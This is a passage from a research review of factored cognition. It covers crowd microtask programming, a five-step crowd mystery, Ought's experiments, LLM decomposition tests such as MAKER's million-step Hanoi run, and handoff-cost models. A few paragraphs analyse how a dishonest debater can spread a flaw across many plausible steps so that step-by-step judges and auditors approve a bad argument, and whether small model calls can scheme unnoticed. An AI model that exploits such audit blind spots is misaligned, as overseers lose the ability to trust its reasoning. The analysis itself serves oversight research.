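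The drop from 164 minutes to 44 is partly due to task size. Aghayi and LaToza measured the time until a developer submitted a first task, and people finish a five-minute task sooner than an ordinary one. The lone developers also spent two-thirds of the session reaching their first submission. In a longer project they would have spread this time over weeks of work, so their advantage in hourly output would probably have grown.

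The experiment also had only two crowds, and no group of seven people sharing the program in the ordinary way. Ordinary teams lose time to coordination too, so the figures can't show whether microtasks are better or worse than normal teamwork.

Aghayi and LaToza did not study the effort of designing the program and preparing it for microtasks. That work required understanding the whole program, and counting the hours spent on it would raise the extra labour above 20 or 30%.

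*Large-Scale Microtask Programming* gives an early summary of what appears to be the same experiment, also with 28 developers, and reports that microtasks raised both code quality and individual productivity. The full account contradicts both claims. It is the better source because it explains how the researchers measured each result, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the effects.

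### Short programming tasks in companies

The Japanese telecommunications company NTT tried the method with outside developers on a real project. Saito, Iimura and colleagues (2020), in *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?*, report that newcomers could start contributing in less than two hours, and that the developers built a small program with few defects. The developers felt that joining was easier than usual and didn't miss face-to-face contact, but they had trouble staying motivated.

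In a later trial, reported in *How many pomodoros do professional engineers need to complete a microtask*, Saito, Iimura and colleagues (2024) followed 17 engineers at two more companies. Most of the engineers had more than ten years' experience. At one company, freelancers worked on a web application for a bus operator, and at the other, employees from other projects helped part-time to build chatbots. The researchers assumed that an hour is too short for useful programming, so they checked whether engineers could finish a microtask within two hours. The engineers finished almost all the microtasks in that time.

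Full-time staff designed each system and wrote a small specification for every microtask. The part-time engineers attended no meetings and couldn't contact each other, but they could ask the staff questions in writing.

| | Bus company, freelancers | Chatbots, employees |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at a microtask | 51 | 58 |
| Accepted | 35 | 31 |
| Rejected by a reviewer | 16 | 0 |
| Cancelled by the engineer | 0 | 27 |
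| Lines of code from part-time engineers | 3,184 of 5,715 | 890 of 1,247 |

In the bus project, reviewers rejected nearly a third of the attempts. In the chatbot project, engineers gave up on nearly half. It took 109 attempts to get 66 accepted pieces of work, even though experienced engineers were working from specifications that were meant to be self-contained. Some of the cancellations may have taken little time, if the engineer returned the specification right after reading it.

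The preparation also took a lot of labour. Three full-time staff built the chatbots over five weeks. If they worked on nothing else, the project used 15 weeks of full-time labour to support 890 lines of code from part-time engineers. Staff would have done some of that design work anyway, and they also wrote the other 357 lines. Neither company ran a similar project without microtasks, so nobody can tell whether microtasks saved or wasted time overall.

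### A mystery passed along five steps

Reading and reasoning are harder to split into short tasks. Tianyi Li and colleagues at Virginia Tech built a workflow in which crowd workers investigate a fictional crime without an expert to guide them. *CrowdIA* (Li, Luther and North, 2018) reports that crowds using it solved two mysteries and narrowly failed to solve a third.

Li, Manns and colleagues (2019), in *Dropping the Baton?*, then examined the third mystery with 325 workers to find out where the reasoning went wrong. The workers have to identify the target of a planned terrorist bombing, which is the New York Stock Exchange. They are given 15 invented intelligence reports, most of them about 400 words long. Ten contain relevant information, and the other five describe similar crimes to mislead the workers.

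The researchers designed the five steps, and the software divided the material among the workers:

1. Workers rate each report as relevant or not.
2. Workers extract the important facts from the relevant reports as short sentences.
3. Workers tag each fact with any location it mentions, and the software collects the facts about each location into a profile.
4. Workers decide which location is the most likely target.
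5. A worker writes up the case for that location, and another reviews it.

Three people voted on each item in steps 1, 3 and 4, and a second person checked the first person's work in steps 2 and 5. Unlike Ought's readers, all the workers knew the goal. Their instructions gave the date and time of the attack, the type of explosive and the names of the four terrorists, and explained that other workers would use the results.

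Li and colleagues varied how much each worker saw at once: one item, three items, or everything the previous step had produced.

| | One item | Three items | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in the chain | 137 | 49 | 13 |
| Relevant reports kept, of 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Misleading reports kept, of 5 | 2 | 1 or 3 | 4 |
| Facts extracted | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Locations considered | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Final answer | a flat in Queens | New York State | Springfield, Virginia |

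(Li and colleagues give both figures for the misleading reports in the three-item chain.)

No chain found the right answer. When each worker saw only one report, the chain lost the answer in step 1. The report that leads to the stock exchange calls a terrorist by an alias, and only a different report reveals whose alias it is. Majority voting couldn't correct this, because all three voters lacked the same clue.

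Workers who saw three or more reports together kept the one about the exchange, but in step 2 none of them extracted the facts about the exchange from it. With more to read, they also skipped three relevant reports entirely in the three-item chain and five in the chain where workers saw everything. Extra context therefore kept workers from dropping the report about the exchange but made them more likely to skip relevant reports.

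The best amount of context depended on the step. Workers judged relevance better when they could compare several reports, but they extracted facts better from one report at a time. In step 4, seeing all the candidates made them easier to compare. Workers in the last chain gave sensible reasons for choosing Springfield, such as telephone calls from a Virginia area code, but the right answer was no longer among their options.

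### How much of the error came from splitting

To separate the errors workers made from the ones they inherited, Li and colleagues ran another chain with one item per worker, but gave each step the correct input. Workers in step 5 wrote a coherent account that contained all six key facts, while the account from the ordinary chain contained one. So the last step was easy for people with good material, and it failed in the ordinary chain because of errors in earlier steps.

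Most workers who received poor material treated the earlier analysis as correct, whereas experts usually go back to the original documents. In step 2, for example, one worker wrote that a terrorist planned to pick up a carpet, but he actually owned the carpet shop. The mistake remained in the final account. Relay's 41 players had a similar problem with one line of code, but they could see all the code.

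Some errors disappeared as each step condensed the material. Workers dropped several irrelevant facts because they couldn't connect them to the case.

Other mistakes had little to do with missing context. One worker listed the carpet shop as a possible target because it had explosives in the basement until 26 April, although the instructions said the attack would be on 30 April. Even with the right reports, workers in step 2 made many errors. The researchers repeated that step with 38 new workers and asked each for at least two facts. Most gave exactly two, and the quality did not improve. Workers earned the local minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and almost anyone on the platform could take part. When the researchers collected extra versions of the final account, three people pasted in news reports about a real bombing in Sri Lanka.

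Li and colleagues had nobody solve the mystery alone, so their study lacks the same comparison as Ought's and can't show how much worse the chains did than one person would have. They note that earlier work found the mystery hard even for one committed analyst. They also used a single mystery, and only 13 people took part in the chain where everyone saw everything. The experiment is still good evidence of how errors pass from one step to the next.

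### Workers who plan the work or cannot change the plan

In Li's mystery, a worker in step 4 who suspected that a location was missing had no way to send the case back to step 1. Li and colleagues found that workers could sometimes recognise poor input and explain what it lacked. They propose letting later workers report it so that someone can redo the earlier step, and cite Retelny and colleagues' similar proposal for a "panic button".

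*Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), a summary on the study-notes website 1Cademy, describes how a fixed plan encourages people to think about their own step rather than the final product and stops them from switching to a better approach when they find one. Teams whose members have roles and can talk to each other can adapt. The notes give no figures, so they don't show how often the problem matters.

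The Turkomatic system asked crowd workers to split up complex tasks as well as do the pieces, which makes it the closest of these studies to Ought's reading sessions. According to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, workers planned poorly without supervision, but did better when the researchers recruited more knowledgeable people and when the person who had set the task could review and edit the work in progress. Li and colleagues also cite Turkomatic as a case where crowds could not adapt a workflow adequately by themselves. Ought's participants understood the research well but finished only a few of their questions, so inexperience is probably not the only reason that splitting tasks is hard.

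### Where these results agree with Ought's and where they do not

In both the crowd studies and Ought's experiments, people who saw only a slice of the evidence couldn't always tell what mattered in it. Li's workers threw out the report that held the answer, and judges in the film-review experiment accepted that a group of activists were high-school pupils. In both cases the missing information was in text they hadn't seen, and having several people judge the same slice didn't supply it. Li's workers also knew the goal, which suggests that telling people what a project is for isn't enough to prevent this mistake.

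The studies differ on how much time splitting adds. Ought's figures for reading questions imply 6 to 24 times as long as one person would take. The receipts took at most about 1.8 times as long, and programming took about 1.2 to 1.3 times as much labour. Part of the gap comes from preparation, which Cheng and colleagues and Aghayi and LaToza did before timing began and Ought's participants did during the session. But preparation is unlikely to explain all of it, because programming would reach even Ought's lower figure only if someone had spent about 110 hours preparing each crowd's four-hour session.

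The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. A running total or a description of one function can hold everything the next person needs, but Ought's participants had to work out what the next person needed while still trying to answer the question.

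## The same idea tested with language models

In October 2019, while contractors were still judging answers about music reviews, Ought planned to automate their work gradually, until language models wrote the subquestions, the experts' answers and the judgements. It had already run small tests with GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year, to find out how far off this was.

In one test, GPT-2 broke questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" into subquestions. A program looked these up on Google, combined the results and got about 30% of the original questions right. In another test, GPT-2 learned from human examples how to plan an estimate, such as estimating the number of cells in a tiny frog by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, which may undercount good plans,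 since splitting the problem differently could also have worked. Ought had to put the examples into a rigid format for the model to learn anything. It called both results weak evidence that the approach was promising.

### Why Ought stopped using people

Ought ended its judging experiments a few months later. *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), which introduced Ought's next project, stated that the goal was to make good reasoning abundant and that "human work is too expensive" for this. For example, the largest music-review tree, which produced no answer, cost about $2,400 in contractors' wages if each of its 195 assignments took half an hour.

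Ought based this decision on cost and scale, and did not present it as a judgment on factored cognition. It still expected AI systems to need factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate to reason better than people, though it called all of these unproven.

The new project was Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. A user could divide a question into smaller ones, attach notes and probabilities to each part, and see the resulting forecast as a curve. People did most of the thinking at first, but Ought planned for language models to take over more of it. The models would start by suggesting relevant factors and eventually propose complete ways to split a question, which the user would accept or reject.

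Stuhlmüller later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that Ought moved on from forecasting because better forecasting software made little difference for many questions. The hard part was the research and reasoning behind a good forecast. Elicit therefore became a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. He called it "our bet on the compositional approach", meaning that developers might safely build powerful AI out of subtasks that people can understand, if this works as well as training one system on final results. Elicit's users also brought real questions, making it easier to choose a suitable task, which Ought had struggled to do in 2018.

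In September 2023 Ought's board (Christiano, Evans and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt) sold the organisation's intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, after an independent valuation. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which is a public benefit corporation, a business legally committed to a public purpose. Elicit announced $9 million in funding and said that over 200,000 researchers used its software every month. Ought kept a stake in the company and expected to do very little for the next few years, although it might resume work if Elicit made a profit.

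### GPT-3 and nested brackets

Tests with language models avoid some possible causes of Ought's difficulties. Copies of one model have the same skill, don't need to agree on norms, and don't lose interest. If they run into the same trouble as Ought's participants, the participants probably weren't the only cause.

The research collective EleutherAI ran an early test of this kind with GPT-3. The model had to work out expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, starting from the innermost brackets. In one version, it saw ten examples with only the answers and had to answer immediately. In the other, the examples showed each line of working, and the model wrote out its own working.

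| Levels of nesting | Correct, answering at once | Correct, writing out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Writing out the steps helped a lot, but accuracy still fell quickly. If each level had been as easy as the first, the model would have got 44% right at two levels and 29% at three. It did worse, which supports EleutherAI's view that the steps themselves became too hard as the expressions grew. At three levels, nearly half of its attempts were also malformed, mostly because of mistakes such as unbalanced brackets.

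In this test, the rules of arithmetic fixed the order of the steps, the examples demonstrated it, and a program could check every line. GPT-3 also saw the whole expression and all its own working. The test therefore provides some evidence about writing down intermediate results, as Cheng and colleagues' receipt task did, but not about solving steps in isolation.

A second test was more like Ought's trees. EleutherAI defined a chain of functions, each of which used the previous one twice. GPT-3 listed the values it needed in response to one prompt, then calculated and combined them in response to further prompts. Splitting the problem again worked better than answering at once, with 22.0% of answers correct against 2.8% at the first level, 5.7% against 0.6% at the second, and 0.9% against 0% at the third. A correct answer at the second level requires two correct answers from the first, and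 if GPT-3 gets each right 22% of the time, it gets both right about 5% of the time. That is close to the measured 5.7%, so errors at lower levels probably explain most of the drop.

The absolute scores may be too low because the sample prompt that EleutherAI published contains errors in its intermediate steps. For example, one line gives 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38, but still reaches the correct total of 76. A model that learns from such examples may make similar mistakes.

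EleutherAI also tested GPT-3 on word problems with five possible answers each. It got between 21% and 22% right, whether or not it saw worked solutions, and guessing would have given 20%. The problems were badly edited, which may be part of the reason. But EleutherAI also pointed out that the worked solutions often left out the hard part, which was realising, for example, that distance is speed times time.

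### Ought's own test on scientific papers

Ought returned to factored cognition with questions that Elicit's users cared about. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023) started from the method Elicit already used. One model picked the paragraph of a paper that seemed most relevant to the question, and a second model, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, answered from that paragraph alone.

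The developers ran this on papers for which they had the right answers. They looked through a record of every model call to find the step that had failed, changed that step or split it further, and tried again. They then measured accuracy on papers they had set aside.

| Question about the paper | Answers tested | Elicit's existing method | Best revised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
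| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Mixed questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The existing method already split the task in two, so these gains don't measure the benefit of splitting over reading the whole paper. Reppert and colleagues ran a closer comparison for the two placebo questions by putting the paper into a single prompt. This got 69% and 30%, versus 98% and 65% for the split version. But models at the time could take in only a few thousand words at once, so the comparison may not hold for later models.

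The developers had two advantages over Ought's reading groups. They could spend as long as they liked finding a good way to split the question, and they could compare each attempt with the right answer.

The most carefully reasoned part of the developers' design contributed little. To decide whether a trial used a placebo, they had the model follow their own reasoning by listing the groups in the trial, describing each, and considering whether participants could tell which group they were in. Almost all of the improvement came from a much cruder procedure they had also added, which asked the model the same question about every paragraph and combined the answers. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94% without any language model, though it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

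The question about keeping to the treatment shows the loss of context more clearly. The papers contained only 56 of the 135 answers, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, better than Elicit's existing method. That method wrongly gave this reply 51 times. Each time, the answer was in a paragraph that the first model had not picked, so the second model never received it. Li and colleagues' crowd workers lost the stock exchange in much the same way.

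Accuracy rose to 77% when the developers supplied the right paragraphs by hand, the role Ought had called an oracle. Even with the relevant text, the model still made errors. Sometimes a paragraph mentioned a trial's groups without identifying the trial. More often the model lacked information about what kind of answer the developers wanted, and reported that compliance was good but left out the numbers that followed.

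Reppert and colleagues tried to fix the first of these faults by having a model insert the missing context into each paragraph in square brackets. They report gains over Elicit's existing method, but most of the gains came from a better way of choosing paragraphs. When the paragraphs were chosen the same way, the brackets raised accuracy on experiments from 55% to 65%, but lowered it on groups from 78% to 75% and on adherence to treatment from 61% to 54%. The inserted text added noise to paragraphs that were already clear enough.

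Showing the model a few questions with an expert's answers worked better. It learned how much detail to give, and its score on treatment adherence rose from 61% to 70%. A few example answers can show a worker what the asker needs, even if the worker never sees the larger question.

Some of these figures are uncertain. The figures for placebo descriptions are based on 20 answers. The answers about treatment came in clusters from the same papers, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of answers from separate papers would.

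### A million moves, one at a time

By 2025 language models could do individual steps much more reliably, and the question became how many they could do in a row. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 discs take 1,048,575. In earlier tests by other researchers, models that worked through the puzzle alone usually succeeded with up to five or six discs and almost always failed with more.

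In MAKER, a system built by Meyerson and colleagues, each copy of a small, cheap model made a single move. Its prompt contained the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the position of the discs and the previous move. The copy returned its own move and the new position, and the next copy received these but none of the earlier history.

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would almost certainly fail somewhere in a million. MAKER therefore asked several copies about every move and continued until one answer was ahead of every other by three votes. If a single copy is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

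1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives only about a 35% chance of getting all the moves right. A lead of three raises this to about 99.9%. With p = 90%, the system would need a lead of eight for a 95% chance of success. The required lead grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

Voting costs so little only because the pieces are small. Two copies of the model will usually agree on a single move, but they will hardly ever agree on every move if each writes out 10,000. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, pieces of 10,000 moves would raise the cost more than ten-thousandfold.

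MAKER made every move correctly, so a long chain of work can succeed even when it is split into short tasks. The position of the 20 discs, like the running total on the receipts, is all the next step needs. It always takes the same form, and nobody has to decide what to include. A Relay player did have to decide, and so would an AI agent writing notes on an unfinished program for a later session. MAKER also caught errors before it passed the work on, whereas the 41 players on the step-number puzzle inherited a faulty line that was already in the code.

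Some errors did recur. Meyerson and colleagues expected at most one or two moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, but found considerably more when they accepted very long answers or repaired badly formatted ones. One move took 18 rounds of voting. To avoid this, they discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted, because confused copies tended to ramble. Past about 700 tokens (short chunks of text), roughly one answer in ten was wrong.

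Meyerson and colleagues did all the splitting themselves and supplied the strategy. A program could check each move against a known solution. They used these checks before the run to choose a model and set the number of votes, but not to correct moves during it. They say they tested only execution, which means following a plan, and not insight, which means finding one. In a preliminary extension, some copies of the model proposed ways to split the multiplication of long numbers and others voted on the proposals. The researchers describe the results as promising, but there are already well-known ways to split long multiplication. They also leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide into steps this easy.

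MAKER is weak evidence about groups of people for other reasons. If people cast three votes on every move and spent ten seconds on each vote, the puzzle would take about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. People also differ in skill, get tired and have to wait for each other.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each copy of the model little context because language models become less reliable as the text in front of them gets longer. People usually understand a puzzle better the longer they spend on it, so a gain from hiding the history from a model doesn't carry over to them.

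### When no single step reveals the flaw

Anyone who looks at a wrong move in the Hanoi puzzle can see that it is wrong. In Barnes and colleagues' debates, however, an honest debater could be sure that a long argument was wrong without being able to say where.

For example, a dishonest argument might have 100 steps, each of which looks 99% likely to be right to both the judge and the honest debater. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%, so both have good reason to doubt the conclusion. But whichever step the honest debater challenges will probably turn out to be right, and under the rules that Barnes and colleagues used, the dishonest debater then wins. If judges rejected all such arguments, they would also have to reject honest ones of the same length, which look the same to them.

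In this situation, the person who wants to mislead the judge does the splitting. No program can check the steps, and a judge who sees only one step learns almost nothing about the whole.

Meyerson and colleagues assume that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at each step. When that assumption fails, voting can make errors more likely. If a misleading step fools 60% of judges, so that p = 40%, a race to a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and a race to a lead of ten does so less than 2% of the time. Ought's film-review judges, who tended to be too trusting, may also have been fooled more often than not.

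Meyerson and colleagues expect small steps to make AI systems safer, because an agent with one narrow purpose is easier to audit and separate agents find it harder to conspire. Their experiment had no agent that tried to cheat. An auditor who approved each step of the 100-step argument would still have approved a bad argument.

Experiments where people judged one- or two-turn debates also gave negative results. Stuhlmüller asked, but did not answer, how much these results came from supervisors having a limited view of the material and how much from particular choices about how people could interact with the models. If the limited view is the cause, better software won't help.

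His own approach at Ought was to avoid debate, in which a strong system writes a whole argument and tries to make it persuasive. In Elicit, many separate model calls each did a small, well-defined job, and developers could inspect every result. He argued that smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed, and that people can more easily give them good feedback on narrow tasks. Because no single call writes the entire argument, it is harder for a model to deliberately hide a flaw across it.

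Accidental flaws can still spread over many steps. Reppert and colleagues found the flaws in their system by comparing its final answers with known answers, then tracing each failure back to a particular model call. This method wouldn't work on a question that nobody has answered yet, because there would be no known answer to compare with.

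## Lost context and coordination costs across the experiments

Ought's four experiments limited people in different ways and ran into different trouble.

| | Limit on each person | Who split the problem | Form of handoff | How Ought checked answers | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 10 minutes per turn | Players, if they chose to | Shared notes and code | Project Euler accepted or rejected the final answer | Players left 36 of 40 puzzles unsolved |
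| Reading comprehension | Usually 90 seconds on one workspace | Participants, during the session | Subquestions and replies | Ought published no scores | Groups finished few questions within the hour |
| Music reviews | 650 characters | Judges, through their questions | A new question with two rival answers | It knew which expert was honest | Trees grew too large to finish |
| Film reviews | One step of an argument, up to about 600 characters | Ought's staff, in advance | None, because judges worked separately on a finished argument | It compared the verdict with that of an expert who had read the review | At the best settings, judges rejected 14 of 24 true claims |

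Relay limited players' time but let them read everything. The music- and film-review experiments limited what judges could read, and Ought reported no time limit for either. The reading sessions limited both time and text. Ought never changed one of these limits while holding the other fixed, so if a participant in a reading session gave a useless answer after 90 seconds, nobody could tell whether another minute or a look at the higher-level question would have helped.

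### How many minutes are left for the problem

The following model shows what can be lost under a time limit. Its numbers are invented because Ought didn't measure how long participants spent reading earlier work or writing notes.

Suppose a session lasts T minutes. A participant spends r minutes catching up and w minutes writing notes for the next person, which leaves

T − r − w

minutes for the problem itself. With T = 10, r = 6 and w = 2, two minutes are left. A problem that needs 60 minutes of work then takes 30 sessions, or 300 minutes.

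In such short sessions, small differences in reading speed matter a great deal. The same problem takes 200 minutes if catching up takes five minutes instead of six, and 600 minutes if it takes seven. In an hour-long session, taking seven minutes instead of six would hardly matter, because 51 minutes would be left instead of 52.

### A ceiling that more people cannot raise

Catch-up time may also grow as notes accumulate. Suppose the first person needs three minutes to understand the puzzle, and each session adds 15 seconds of reading for everyone who comes later. After n earlier sessions, r = 3 + 0.25n. With T = 10 and w = 2, the first person has 5 minutes for the problem, the second has 4.75, and the 21st has no time left.

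The first 20 people work for a total of 200 minutes, but only 52.5 of those minutes are useful. The group never finishes a 60-minute problem, however many people join.

If a is the first person's useful time and g is the extra reading that each session creates, the ceiling is

a² / (2g) + a / 2.

Because a is squared, slightly longer sessions raise the ceiling a lot. With the same values for reading and notes:

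| Session length | Most useful work the chain can ever do | Sessions needed for a 60-minute problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 52.5 minutes | Never finished |
| 12 minutes | 101.5 minutes | 11 |
| 15 minutes | 205 minutes | 7 |
| 30 minutes | about 21 hours | 3 |
| 60 minutes | about 101 hours | 2 |

With hour-long sessions, the first person does 55 minutes of the work. The next person catches up in a little over three minutes and does the remaining five minutes of work. There is still a ceiling, but this problem is far below it.

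Relay's results can't show whether its players hit such a ceiling. Chains averaged seven turns, which produce about 30 minutes of useful work in the ten-minute version of the model. An average chain would therefore have run out of players halfway through a 60-minute problem.

Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, found a similar ceiling in a model of how knowledge builds up over generations. Each simulated person has a fixed amount of effort to use in their lifetime. They copy what the previous generation knew, one item at a time and in order, and use whatever effort is left to look for something new. In one version, each person has 1,000 units of effort, copying an item takes 5 and each attempt at a new item takes 10. Once people know about 200 items, copying takes up all their effort and discovery stops.

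Bigger budgets and easier copying raised the ceiling in these simulations. Larger populations did too, but only up to a point. When newcomers could copy the best available item at every stage, populations above about 100 did no better, because somebody had usually already found the best option. A relay gains even less from extra people, because they work one after another on the same solution.

Mesoudi also cites an analysis of 294 scientists and inventors, in which the age at which people were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000, mostly because they spent longer in training. This suggests that catching up can take a growing share of a career, but it doesn't show that the same happens over an afternoon of ten-minute turns. Other simulations, such as those in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*,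 also use the fixed budget, but they assume it, so they aren't separate evidence for it.

### Assumptions behind the ceiling

The ten-minute chain stalls because the model assumes that nobody learns, nobody tidies the notes and no part of the problem is self-contained. Dropping any one of these assumptions lets the group finish.

- Suppose that four people take turns and remember what they have already read. On returning, each needs the usual three minutes plus 45 seconds for the three sessions they missed. Catch-up time stops growing, and the group finishes in 14 sessions.
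- Suppose that every fifth person only tidies, and leaves notes that take three minutes to read again. The group finishes in 16 sessions, including three spent entirely on tidying.
- Suppose that half of the work consists of self-contained tasks that take one minute to read and one to report on. Four sessions cover these tasks and eight cover the rest. This leaves out the time somebody needs to find the tasks, describe them and fit the results together.

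The ceiling also depends on how the notes grow. If sessions that achieve little also add little to read, catch-up time should grow with the work done, not the number of sessions. With three seconds of extra reading for every useful minute, the ten-minute chain can get close to 100 useful minutes, and it finishes the 60-minute problem in 18 sessions.

Mesoudi's model has the same weak point, because it assumes that people must learn every earlier item before they can add a new one. Mathematics comes fairly close to this, and Mesoudi notes that British students learn its main ideas in roughly the order in which people discovered them. But Mesoudi accepts that the assumption may not hold in every field.

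The model also leaves out mistakes. If each turn had a 2% chance of adding an error that nobody noticed, a chain of 41 turns would have a 56% chance of containing at least one. Later players would then build on wrong work, and some of their useful minutes would be wasted.

### How long programmers take to resume work

Six minutes of catch-up time is plausible, judging by how slowly programmers resume work even on their own code. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed almost 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, counting any break of at least 15 minutes as the end of a session. In sessions where programmers changed any code, they made their first change within a minute only 10% of the time and took more than half an hour about 30% of the time.

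Some programmers went back to the last code they had edited, which should be the easiest place to resume. Even so, they took more than five minutes to make their first change in about four cases out of ten. Others looked through different parts of the program first and usually took longer.

A ten-minute limit would have ended many of these sessions before the programmer changed anything. But part of the delay is useful work, since someone looking for a bug may have to read code for half an hour before changing a line. The recordings also don't show why people stopped, or whether they came back to the same task. The figures are therefore better read as an upper limit on catch-up time.

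Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted* gives a delay of 10 to 15 minutes, but its 10,000 sessions from 86 programmers seem to be largely the same recordings. Relay players had the added difficulty of reading strangers' code, but a Project Euler solution is usually much shorter than a company's software.

### Losses that longer sessions, better notes or lasting teams could cut

Ought's experiments did not test whether longer sessions would have helped. Every Relay turn lasted ten minutes, and Ought reported no separate result for the one reading session without a time limit. The evidence for longer sessions is arithmetic like that above and anecdotes, such as the player who sometimes spent a whole turn reading. The case is still strong for problems like Relay's, because a person who has already spent six minutes understanding a puzzle can keep working on it.

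Researchers have tested better notes more directly outside Relay. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to resume interrupted work. In a laboratory study, some programmers also received an automatic record of their activity, either a summary or a chronological list with pieces of the code. Programmers with either record completed their tasks at twice the rate of those who had only notes.

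These programmers were returning to their own work, so the record may have helped mainly by reminding them of things they already knew, which it could not do for a stranger. The result still suggests that people leave useful things out of their notes, and that software can record some of them without taking the writer's time.

Hospital handoffs are closer to Relay, because the incoming doctor may not have met the patient. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* compared nine sites before and after they adopted a standard handoff procedure. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Doctors included more of the 14 pieces of information specified in the programme, but a spoken handoff still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

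Something else might have improved at these hospitals during the same period, but the rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, so a general improvement in patients' health is a less likely explanation. The study shows that a better handoff doesn't have to take longer when people know in advance what the next person will need. Doctors hand over patients every day and can agree on a checklist, while relay players were each working on a puzzle for the first time and had to guess what mattered.

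Ought wanted lasting teams because of what it saw in its sessions, but it published no results from its later Relay teams. Evidence from companies is indirect. *Unpacking Team Familiarity* used data on every software project that a large Indian outsourcing firm completed over three years. Having worked together before improved a team's performance significantly more when members had done so in the same place than when they had worked from different locations. The firm did not assign people to teams at random, so other differences between the teams may explain part of this result. If the finding holds for online groups, keeping the same people together will help them less than it helps colleagues in one office.

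Some of the coordination overhead in Ought's experiments had little to do with the problem being solved. Ought found scheduling work by hand harder than expected and switched to automatic scheduling, but didn't report how much time this saved. Most of the time on the two-month tree in the music-review game was probably spent waiting. People could reduce the waiting by working at the same time, but Ought didn't try this.

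Scheduling could itself add work. Ought wanted its question-answering system to eventually decide who should do what, by answering questions such as which workspace to show a particular user next. People would spend some of their short sessions on these questions until a program had learned to answer them.

### When the meaning depends on the whole text

Better notes can't help when no short note contains what the next person needs. Ought gives the example of a review that spends two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde but never calls it that. Two or three quotations from those paragraphs might not convey that the film is avant-garde.

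Tasks with explicit rules don't have this problem. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested a program on the lambda calculus, a small formal language for describing computations. He worked out two short expressions by answering a series of small questions, and the program stored his steps. According to Ought, the program could then evaluate every later expression without help, including ones whose calculation never ends. Each step depended only on the symbols it was given, so working one step at a time lost no context.

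In the session model, if a reader needs the whole text to understand it, r is at least R, the number of minutes the text takes to absorb. A newcomer can then contribute only in a session longer than R + w. R is about four minutes for a film review, so Ought could have avoided the loss by letting judges read the whole review, which it deliberately withheld.

For larger problems, R may be longer than any session people can offer. If the background takes three hours to absorb and each session lasts one hour, a series of newcomers would never get to the problem, but one person who returned every week and remembered the reading could start contributing in the fourth session. A lasting team can therefore reduce this loss too, as long as its members keep coming back and each does the reading.

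Splitting the text among many people takes much more work when the important facts are in different places. In the crowd workers' mystery, one report used an alias that only another report explained. At 250 words a minute, one person could read all 15 reports in about 24 minutes. Showing somebody each of the 105 possible pairs would take about five and a half hours of reading. If the clue depended on three reports, the 455 possible groups of three would take about 36 hours. Somebody would still have to combine the results.

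Ought inferred this kind of loss from individual failed arguments and didn't test it separately. The crowd mystery came closer to a test, because the researchers varied how many reports each worker saw, and only workers who saw one at a time threw out the crucial report. But that was a single mystery, and seeing more reports led to other mistakes.

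## Whether the results count against splitting hard problems in general

Ought claimed little about whether hard problems in general can be split into short tasks, but others have drawn larger conclusions from its experiments. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, drew the bluntest conclusions in an August 2022 essay. He called it a rant and warned that it gave his raw intuitions, and that his considered opinions were usually kinder. Much of the dispute took place in the essay's comments, where critics and supporters argued mostly from work experience and economic theory.

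### Wentworth's case

Wentworth mainly criticised the thought experiment's endless tree of helpers, which he called an infinite bureaucracy and expected to work as badly as real bureaucracies. Supporters say that the helpers, unlike officials, would all be trying to help. Wentworth answered that most officials are also decent people trying to help. In his view, organisations struggle because it is hard to coordinate people and draw clean boundaries between their jobs, and good intentions solve neither problem.

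He guessed that optimism about splitting came from researchers who had gone straight from university into alignment. He thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know that people are bad at splitting up thinking work. He asked readers to test this guess by reporting their own experience.

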